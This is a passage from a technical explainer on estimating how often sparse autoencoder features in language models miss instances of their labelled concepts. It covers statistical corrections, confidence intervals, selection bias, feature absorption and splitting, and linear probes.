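A second detector can find instances that the first misses. In the typhoid example, Storey and colleagues add a test that detects 85% of cases. If its errors are independent of the culture's, at least one of the two tests is positive in 92.5% of cases. But the added test also gives false positives in 15% of healthy people, and accepting a positive from either test counts those people as cases. Combining detectors this way therefore suits those that rarely give false positives.

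Two detectors can also be used to estimate roughly how many instances both miss. Suppose a judge finds 200 confirmed instances and a keyword search finds 150, with 120 in common. The judge has found 80% of the keyword search's instances. If the detectors fail independently, the judge has also found about 80% of all instances, so there are about 250 in total and 20 that neither has found. If both detectors are better at finding obvious instances, the true total is higher. Comparing the unit's firing rate on the 120 shared instances with its rate on the 110 that only one detector found would show whether the unit fires less often on less obvious instances.

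Researchers often save effort by rechecking only the inputs where the unit and the detector disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reports that this practice, called discrepancy analysis, produces biased estimates. Suppose a detector flags 100 passages, of which 60 are real instances, and the unit fires on 30 of the real instances and 20 of the other 40 passages. Rechecking only the 50 passages where the unit doesn't fire removes 20 false flags and leaves 30 real misses. The 20 false flags where the unit does fire are not rechecked and still count as hits, so the measured sensitivity is 50/80, or 63%, instead of 30/60, or 50%.

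Latent class models treat the truth as unknown and estimate it from how several tests agree. A unit and two detectors can produce eight patterns of yes and no, and because the shares of these patterns add up to one, only seven of them are independent. If all errors are independent, there are also seven unknowns, namely the base rate and two error rates for each of the three tests. Allowing each pair to have correlated errors adds six more unknowns, and *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (2019) points out that the data can't then determine them all without further assumptions. It adds that models with different assumptions about dependence can all fit the data well and still give different sensitivities. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, note that researchers often can't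 tell whether tests have dependent errors. Careful hand labels on a sample are therefore more useful than a more elaborate model.

### Finding enough instances of a rare concept

Finding 300 instances of a concept takes about 230,000 random tokens if its base rate is 0.13%, and 300 million if it occurs on one token in a million. Getting activations for that many tokens takes fairly little compute, but labelling them is expensive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* estimates that having three people label every image in its dataset would cost about $600 for one neuron and one explanation.

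The study reduced this to $0.72 by having two raters label each of 90 images. A cheap image model predicted which images contained the concept. The researchers then drew images with a probability that depended on both this prediction and the neuron's activation, and weighted each image by the inverse of its chance of selection. They added a small constant so that every image could be drawn, because weighting cannot correct for images that can never be drawn.

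Rating errors also matter more for rare concepts. The raters in that study were wrong 13% of the time. If a concept appeared in 1% of images and each image got a single rating, images wrongly rated as containing the concept would outnumber those correctly rated as containing it by about 15 to one.

The sample must include some inputs that the detector rejects, or the estimate will cover only the instances that the detector can find. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example in which an imaging test is abnormal in 100 of 500 patients. Doctors biopsy 75 of these 100 and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal images and find disease in five. Among the biopsied patients, the imaging test detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But only one in ten patients with normal images had a biopsy, so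 the five cases found there represent about 50. Scaling up the abnormal group in the same way gives about 67 cases, so the corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

Because the weights on rejected inputs are so large, the result can depend on a few cases. In the same example, the corrected sensitivity would be 77% if doctors had found two cases among the 40 patients and 87% if they had found one. The weights can be far larger for a rare concept. If a researcher checks 500 of 990,000 rejected passages, each instance found counts as 1,980 instances in the estimate.

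### Intervals for small samples

Only the instances count towards the precision of a sensitivity estimate. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive margins of error for several statistics. With $n$ independent instances, the estimated sensitivity is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 300 instances and 95% confidence, the margin is 7.8 percentage points, however many other tokens the researcher has processed.

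This margin is cautious because it holds for any true sensitivity. The Wilson interval is usually narrower and also works for small samples:

$$\frac{\hat S + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat S(1-\hat S)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

$\hat S$ is the measured sensitivity and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If a unit fires on five of ten texts, the interval runs from 24% to 76%. If it fires on all ten, the interval still extends down to 72%.

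A score from ten texts is therefore too rough to describe one feature, but scores from many features can support conclusions about the group. If all 1,347 interpretable features that Tian and colleagues tested had a true sensitivity of 80%, chance alone would produce about 44 scores of 0.5 or less, and they found 82. They also found 23 scores of 0.2 or less, which chance would almost never produce, so at least some of these features are insensitive.

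If a unit has no misses in a test, the number of trials can be used to calculate an upper limit on its true miss rate. If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent trials is $(1-m)^n$. For 300 trials, this chance is 5% when $m$ is about 1%, so a researcher who sees no misses can be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most about 1%. For other sample sizes, the 95% limit is approximately $3/n$.

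### Tokens from the same document

These calculations assume every instance is an independent trial, but tokens from one document share a topic, an author and a language. A unit that fires on one Arabic word in a news article will probably fire on the next. If 300 Arabic tokens come from ten articles, and the unit either fires throughout an article or misses all of it, the sample contains only ten independent trials. If the unit missed none of them, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 26%, not 1%.

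Resampling by cluster accounts for the correlation between instances in the same document. The researcher draws documents at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original sample, keeping all the instances in each one, and recalculates the sensitivity. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the confidence interval.

The right cluster to resample depends on the claim. Karne wanted to know how features in general behave on Serbian text, and each feature appeared with several sentences, so Karne resampled whole features. Resampling individual feature-sentence pairs gave narrower intervals. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used 82 scientific papers as clusters. Each of its 10,000 resampling rounds also drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, so the intervals included uncertainty about the judge.

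If the unit fired on every instance in the data, every round of resampling gives 100% and the interval has no width, because resampling can't produce a miss that isn't in the data. The $3/n$ limit, with $n$ as the number of documents, is then a safer guide.

Texts written for a test can also be related to one another. Tian and colleagues asked for all ten of a feature's texts in one request, which gave more variety than separate requests. But if the writer misreads the excerpts, all ten texts may share the mistake.

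### Choosing the best of thousands of features

Researchers often start with a concept and search a dictionary for the feature that matches it best. The best match's score is usually too high, because the top-scoring feature tends to owe its place partly to chance as well as to a good match. If 16,384 features each have a true sensitivity of 50% and are all tested on ten texts that contain the concept, about 16 will fire on all ten and appear to have a sensitivity of 100%.

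Picking the highest-scoring feature tends to overstate its sensitivity, and testing on more instances reduces this error but doesn't remove it. With 300 instances, the standard error at a sensitivity of 50% is 2.9 points, so the best of 1,000 equally good features with independent errors will score about nine points too high on average. The margin of error from Yan and colleagues has to grow from 7.8 to about 15 points to hold for all 16,384 features at once.

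Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the same effect on language model leaderboards. They ranked the models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the top model's score was off by an average of 2.38 percentage points, and a correction that resamples the tasks reduced this to 0.73. A search through a dictionary usually has many more candidates and may have fewer instances, so the inflation can be much larger.

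Choosing the best-scoring threshold for each feature also inflates the estimate. *MAxBench* (2026) gives each feature its best score over nine thresholds and keeps the top 16 features. This is a reasonable way to find candidates, but the selected features' scores would overstate how well they detect the concept.

Adjusting the significance threshold for the number of features tested limits false discoveries but doesn't lower the inflated scores of the features that pass. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared 24,576 features with labels for whether a statement was correct. At the usual 5% level, about 1,200 features would pass by chance. With the adjusted threshold, 307 passed, but the strongest correlation was only 0.238, which accounts for less than 6% of the variance.

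The simplest remedy is to choose the feature on one set of documents and measure its sensitivity on another. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents searched for features that matched given concepts, testing candidates on their own texts. When the benchmark ran the chosen features on eight new Portuguese sentences, the one Google's Gemini had chosen missed several. Eight sentences can expose a bad choice, but a feature that fires on all eight could still miss nearly a third of instances.

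Testing a feature on new documents corrects for chance matches but not for the detector's errors. A search over thousands of features favours the one that best matches the detector's labels, including the wrong ones. That feature will do just as well on new documents labelled by the same detector, so the final test needs labels from people or from a different detector.

### A worked protocol for one feature

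Suppose a researcher wants to measure a neuroscience feature's sensitivity. The counts below are invented.

1. Write down what counts as neuroscience, and fix the passage length and the firing threshold. Divide the documents into two sets, and use the first to choose the feature and refine the judge's prompt.
2. Take one passage from each of 100,000 documents in the second set, so that no two passages share a document. Run a language model judge and a keyword search on all of them.
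3. Have people check a random sample from each group in the table, without seeing the feature's activations or the detectors' verdicts.
4. Weight each checked passage by the number of passages it represents.

| Group | Passages | Checked | Real instances | Feature fires on | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 400 | 400 | 300 | 240 | 1 |
| Flagged only by the keyword search | 600 | 200 | 40 | 20 | 3 |
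| Flagged by neither | 99,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 33 |

The estimated sensitivity is (240 + 3 × 20)/(300 + 3 × 40) = 300/420, or 71%. Without the weights it would be 76%. The 95% interval runs from about 66% to 77%, but it leaves out any instances that neither detector flagged. None turned up in 3,000 checks, which limits them to about 0.1% of the 99,000 passages, or 99. If there were 99 and the feature missed them all, its sensitivity would be 300/519, or 58%. The researcher should report the 58% alongside the interval, and measure precision on a separate sample of the feature's firings.

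## Why units miss: divided labour, absorption and concepts that were never theirs

A feature can miss an instance of its labelled concept for at least four reasons. For example, the brain sciences feature in Claude 3 Sonnet did not fire on a passage about nerve fibres and scar tissue. The judge may have been wrong to count the passage as neuroscience. The feature may respond only to neuroscience as a field of study, which would make its label too broad. Another feature may represent the topic in passages like this one. Or the SAE may have no feature for the topic in such passages, even though the model recognises it.

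| Explanation | Observation that supports it |
|---|---|
| The detector is wrong | People who read the missed inputs don't find the concept in them |
| The label is too broad | A narrower label fits the inputs on which the feature fires and excludes the missed ones |
| Another feature has taken over | Another feature fires on the missed inputs, and switching it off impairs the model's use of the concept |
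| The dictionary has not captured the concept | No feature or small group of features picks out the missed inputs, but a classifier trained on the model's activations does |

More than one explanation can hold for the same feature. For example, a label is often too broad because other features cover the rest of the concept. A researcher can check misses by hand or try a narrower label using only the missed inputs and the feature itself. Testing the other explanations requires looking at the rest of the dictionary and the model's own activations.

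### Several features for one concept

Other features filled the gaps that Bricken and colleagues noticed in their main Arabic feature. One fired on the prefix "al-" where the main feature had missed it, and another fired on the first token of characters split across tokens. In Hebrew, a separate feature fired on the token \xd7 and helped the model predict the tokens that complete the character.

This division depends on the size of the dictionary. For example, an SAE with 512 features had one base64 feature, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. With 4,096 features there were three, and with 16,384 there were many more. Bricken and colleagues call this *feature splitting*. The label "base64" therefore fits the feature in the smallest dictionary but is too broad for any of the three in the next one.

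One of the three fires mostly on letters and another mostly on single digits. Digits need separate treatment because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, such as "89". A token with a single digit is therefore never followed by another digit, so the digit feature gives digits much less weight as the next token. The third feature seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responds strongly to "ICAgICAg", the base64 encoding of six spaces. Its top examples contain base64 that decodes to ordinary text, and none of the other two features' top examples do.

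Some of the instances a feature misses are not covered by any other feature. The DNA feature sometimes misses the first few tokens of a sequence. It is the only feature in its dictionary devoted to DNA, so no other DNA feature accounts for those tokens.

Results for topics in a larger model were mixed. Among the features that fired where Anthropic's topic features did not, one tended to fire on text very close to the word "brain". Anthropic's researchers also charted which of the top-rated passages activated each of the 50 most responsive features. The passages seemed to fall into several types, with different features active on each.

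Even so, they could not find a combination of interpretable features that accounted for every clear instance of a topic. One possible reason is that the dictionary was far too small. Chris Olah of Anthropic notes that an SAE with 13 million features had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections. He estimates that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found. He calls the missing features "dark matter".

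### How absorption silences a general feature

The base64 feature fires on letters and skips single digits, so its misses follow a rule. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found misses that nobody could guess from a feature's label, and traced them to how SAEs are trained.

Their concepts were the first letters of words. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to give, and recorded the model's activations at the new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on these activations and used the direction defined by its weights as the reference for the concept, such as "starts with S". They then looked for the SAE feature most closely aligned with that direction.

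In one SAE with 16,000 features, the best feature for words starting with S had an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most of these words but not on "short", where a feature for variants of "short" fired instead. This second feature was only about a fifth as well aligned with the probe as the S feature, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

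Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model used that contribution. Switching off the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than switching off any other feature. After they removed the part of the feature that lay along the probe direction, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the "short" feature as its source for the information that "short" starts with S.

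Training rewards this arrangement. A common way to keep few features active is to penalise the sum of their activations. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" each have their own direction, and both are present at strength 1 in the word "short".

| | "Starts with S" feature | "Short" feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Snake", separate features | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Short", separate features | 1 | 1 | 2 |
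| "Snake", with absorption | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Short", with absorption | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In *feature absorption*, a specific feature also represents a general concept, and the general feature stays at zero when the specific one fires. For example, the direction of the "short" feature is the sum of the original "short" and "starts with S" directions, so one feature reconstructs the whole activation. The S feature then has to stay at zero on "short", or the reconstruction would contain "starts with S" twice.

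Absorption can also be partial. If the S feature fires at $1-\delta$ on "short", the "short" feature can supply the remaining $\delta$, and the average penalty is

$$p_{\text{general only}} + (2-\delta)\,p_{\text{both}}$$

Chanin and colleagues prove that the reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1, so the penalty alone determines which solution in this family is best, and it is lowest with full absorption. In their toy model, a general concept is present in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The average penalty is 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30 with separate features and 0.25 with full absorption. Full absorption lowers the general feature's sensitivity from 100% to 80% but leaves its precision at 100%.

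In the proof, the "short" direction can grow longer. If every direction must have length 1, as in some SAEs, the "short" feature has to fire at 1.41 and the average loss is 0.27, which is still lower than without absorption. The SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained on the toy data did learn absorption. When the concepts occurred independently, it recovered all of them.

The usual measures of an SAE's quality can't reveal absorption, because the reconstruction stays perfect. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) note in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* that an SAE can have an overall reconstruction score of 0.99 even when 5% of its features behave incorrectly.

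Absorption also makes the firing threshold matter more. When the general concept varied in strength in the toy model, its feature fired at 1.00 when that concept was present alone. When both concepts were present, the feature fired at only 0.22 with both at full strength, and not at all if the general concept's strength fell to 0.75. The 0.22 activation would count as a hit with a threshold of zero but as a miss with a threshold of 0.5.

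### How common absorption is

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues first rule out ordinary splitting, such as one SAE's separate features for words starting with "l" and with "L". They add features to a letter's set as long as each one raises F1 by more than 0.03. They then collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these features fires.

A word counts as absorbed if one other feature has by far the largest effect on the model's spelling of it and is at least slightly aligned with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe gets right. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. This may help explain why Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in wider dictionaries.

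They consider their rates conservative, because the method does not count cases where several features share the absorbed concept or the general feature fires weakly. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the rates depend on three thresholds set by hand and have no estimate of false positives.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, repeated the first-letter test on 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. They counted a word as absorbed if another feature supplied at least 40% of the activation along the probe direction, rather than switching features off. TopK SAEs with 65,000 features absorbed 22% to 32% of the words when 20 to 40 features were active per word. TopK SAEs with at least 160 active features absorbed at most 2.4%, and SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty absorbed at most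 7.8%.

Allowing more active features therefore removes most of the absorption but creates a different problem. The table shows each letter's main feature in TopK SAEs with 65,000 features.

| | 40 active | 160 active | 640 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the main feature fires when a more specific one does | 41% | 91% | 99% |
| Precision for the letter | 80% | 42% | 16% |
| F1 for the letter | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
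| Letters for which it fires on at least half of the words | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

With 640 active features, the main feature hardly ever stays silent when a more specific one fires, but it responds to about nine letters.

### Overlapping concepts and misses without absorption

Chanin and colleagues attribute absorption to a hierarchy in which every instance of the specific concept is also an instance of the general one. Zhang and colleagues dispute this. Of the 7,067 absorbing features they found, none fired mostly where the letter's main feature also fired.

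The definition of absorption accounts for part of this result. An absorbing feature fires where the letter's feature doesn't, so the tokens it fires on will seldom be among those the letter's feature fires on. The feature for "short" could fail the same test, even though "short" always starts with S. Better evidence is that about half of the tokens on which absorbing features fire don't start with the letter.

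In one SAE, the feature for S missed 682 test tokens, 306 of which were absorbed by another feature that responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token. This second feature fires on "stasis" but also on "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens start with S. The feature for S also responds to something slightly different from its label, roughly "S near the start". The two concepts overlap on tokens that begin with "st", where the SAE uses the more specific feature.

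The toy model tested only mild overlap of this kind. When the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature still fired on inputs with both, but at 0.67 instead of 1.00. By comparison, the "st" feature fires outside its letter 44% of the time.

In TopK SAEs, the general feature often fails to fire because too many other features score higher. With 20 active features, the letter's feature had a positive score on 85% to 96% of the tokens where only a more specific feature fired. The SAE set it to zero because at least 20 other features had higher scores.

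Most misses are not caused by absorption. Zhang and colleagues took, for each letter, the most selective feature that fired on at least 70% of its tokens. Only 19% of the tokens these features missed were absorbed. Across SAEs, the share of a letter's tokens that its features missed had a correlation of just 0.15 with the absorption rate, so a high miss rate is not evidence of absorption. Some very sparse SAEs have no feature that represents a given letter, so they miss many tokens without any other feature taking over. When the researchers counted only missed tokens on which another feature associated with the letter fired, the correlation rose to 0.95, as expected, because that count is close to the definition of absorption.

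### SAE designs meant to reduce absorption

A narrower dictionary absorbs less, but if it has fewer features than the model has concepts, it can lower its reconstruction error by merging concepts that tend to occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calls this hedging. Several newer designs change the SAE's structure or training instead of narrowing the dictionary.

In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) attribute splitting to the assumption that every concept is a single direction. Models represent the months, for example, as a ring. Suppose an SAE can use only one feature at a time to reconstruct a point on a circle. Each direction works only for nearby points, so keeping the error within 10% of the radius takes 32 features, and keeping it within 5% takes 63. A unit with two coordinates could describe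 every point exactly.

Their design therefore replaces single features with small groups of directions that switch on and off together. In Mistral-7B, they selected 77 ordinary features and eight groups that responded to month names. The 12 features that contributed most to the representation of months supplied 28% of the features' total activation, while two groups supplied 67% of the groups' total. The groups also showed less absorption than ordinary SAEs in GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately in the GPT-2 comparisons with matched budgets.

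Jin, Wang and colleagues, in *C²R*, keep single directions but change the training. An ordinary SAE chooses features to minimize its loss on each input separately, so it can represent the same concept with different features on different inputs. They add a penalty that encourages consistent choices across inputs. *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges the features in a hierarchy and uses the first-letter task to measure absorption. Success on that task would show that a design handles spelling, but the result may not carry over to topics such as neuroscience.

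Claims of reduced absorption are also hard to compare because "absorption" has several meanings. *HiPACE* (2026) separates three questions: whether the dictionary contains a feature aligned with the general concept, whether a more specific feature fires on a given input, and whether a feature skips some of its concept's instances. A dictionary could contain a well-aligned feature that still skips many instances. The reported improvement in Matryoshka SAEs concerns skipped instances, so it is relevant to sensitivity.

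### Scoring a group of features

If several features share a concept, a researcher can count the concept as detected whenever any of them fires. The group's sensitivity is the fraction of the concept's instances on which at least one feature fires. Adding features cannot lower it, but false alarms accumulate. The table extends the earlier example of 1,300 Arabic tokens in a million, with invented counts for the added features.

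| Features in the group | Arabic tokens detected | False alarms | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Arabic feature | 810 | 190 | 62% | 81% | 0.70 |
| Plus first tokens of split characters | 1,060 | 340 | 82% | 76% | 0.79 |
| Plus the prefix "al-" | 1,180 | 360 | 91% | 77% | 0.83 |
| Plus a feature for all non-Latin scripts | 1,280 | 6,360 | 98% | 17% | 0.29 |

The last feature detects 100 more Arabic tokens but adds 6,000 false alarms. Zhang and colleagues' rule for letters, which adds a feature only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03, would exclude it.

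Large groups of features can look sensitive by chance, especially when tested on whole passages. If 50 unrelated features each fired at random on one token in 10,000, at least one would fire in 47% of 128-token passages. A fair test therefore also runs the group on passages without the concept.

In the chess models, groups of precise features together recovered most of the board. Requiring all the features in a group to fire instead removes false alarms but adds misses. Zhang and colleagues tried this with broad features on photographs of tench, a kind of fish. Requiring five features to fire together gave an F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.45 for the best feature alone.

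Both methods assume that features combine in a predictable way. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this by adding adjectives to nouns. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features that fire on "shovel" should also fire on that word in "yellow shovel", perhaps along with features for "yellow". Wide enough SAEs behaved this way in a toy model with known concepts. In real language models, the active features changed in ways that did not match people's sense of how much the meaning had changed. Some features in a group chosen on plain mentions of a concept may therefore not fire when the text describes the concept in more detail.

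Bolik and colleagues also compared words by how many active features they shared. The resulting clusters matched human categories such as "bird" no better than clusters based on the model's raw activations, so using the whole set of active features doesn't guarantee a match with human concepts.

### Probes and what the activations contain

A group can fail because the concept isn't in the model's activations or because the SAE hasn't captured it. A linear probe helps tell these apart. The researcher trains it on the same activations that the SAE receives, using the detector's labels, and tests it on new inputs. If the probe detects the missed instances, the information was available to the SAE. If it doesn't, the model may not represent the concept there, or may represent it in a form that a weighted sum can't detect.

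The probe learns from the detector's labels, so it can't show that the detector is right. A probe trained on the base64 proxy, for example, would learn to accept hexadecimal strings. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information, which is why Chanin and colleagues also switched features off.

Probes usually beat single features, as they did for chess positions and protein helices. In the first-letter task, no SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested matched the probe's F1. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a probe predicted the error in a neutrino's reconstructed direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no single feature passed the study's tests for that concept.

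The comparison favours the probe, which learns from labels and can combine every number in the activation vector (256 in the neutrino model). An SAE feature is learned without labels and is scored on its own. A low score for the best feature therefore doesn't mean the SAE has lost the concept.

Training another probe on the activations of all the SAE's features can settle that question. If this probe detects the concept and no single feature does, the concept is present but spread over many features. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) trained probes to sort images into 100 classes, using either the raw activations of three vision models or the features of SAEs trained on those activations. Nearly all the probes for DINOv3 and BLIP, including those trained on SAE features, were more than 90% accurate. Accuracy was lower for the third model,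 CLIP.

Zhang and colleagues' results for first letters show how a probe can separate misses that look alike. For some letters, the most selective feature that covered most of the letter's tokens also covered a second letter. These features typically missed 22% of the original letter's tokens, but the probe classified 93% of the missed tokens correctly, so the information was available to the SAE. For other letters, the feature covered no second letter and typically missed only 3% of the tokens, but the probe classified just 36% of those correctly. Many of the missed tokens were parts of non-English words, such as Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-". The model represents the first letter of these words only weakly, so a better dictionary is unlikely to recover the missed tokens.
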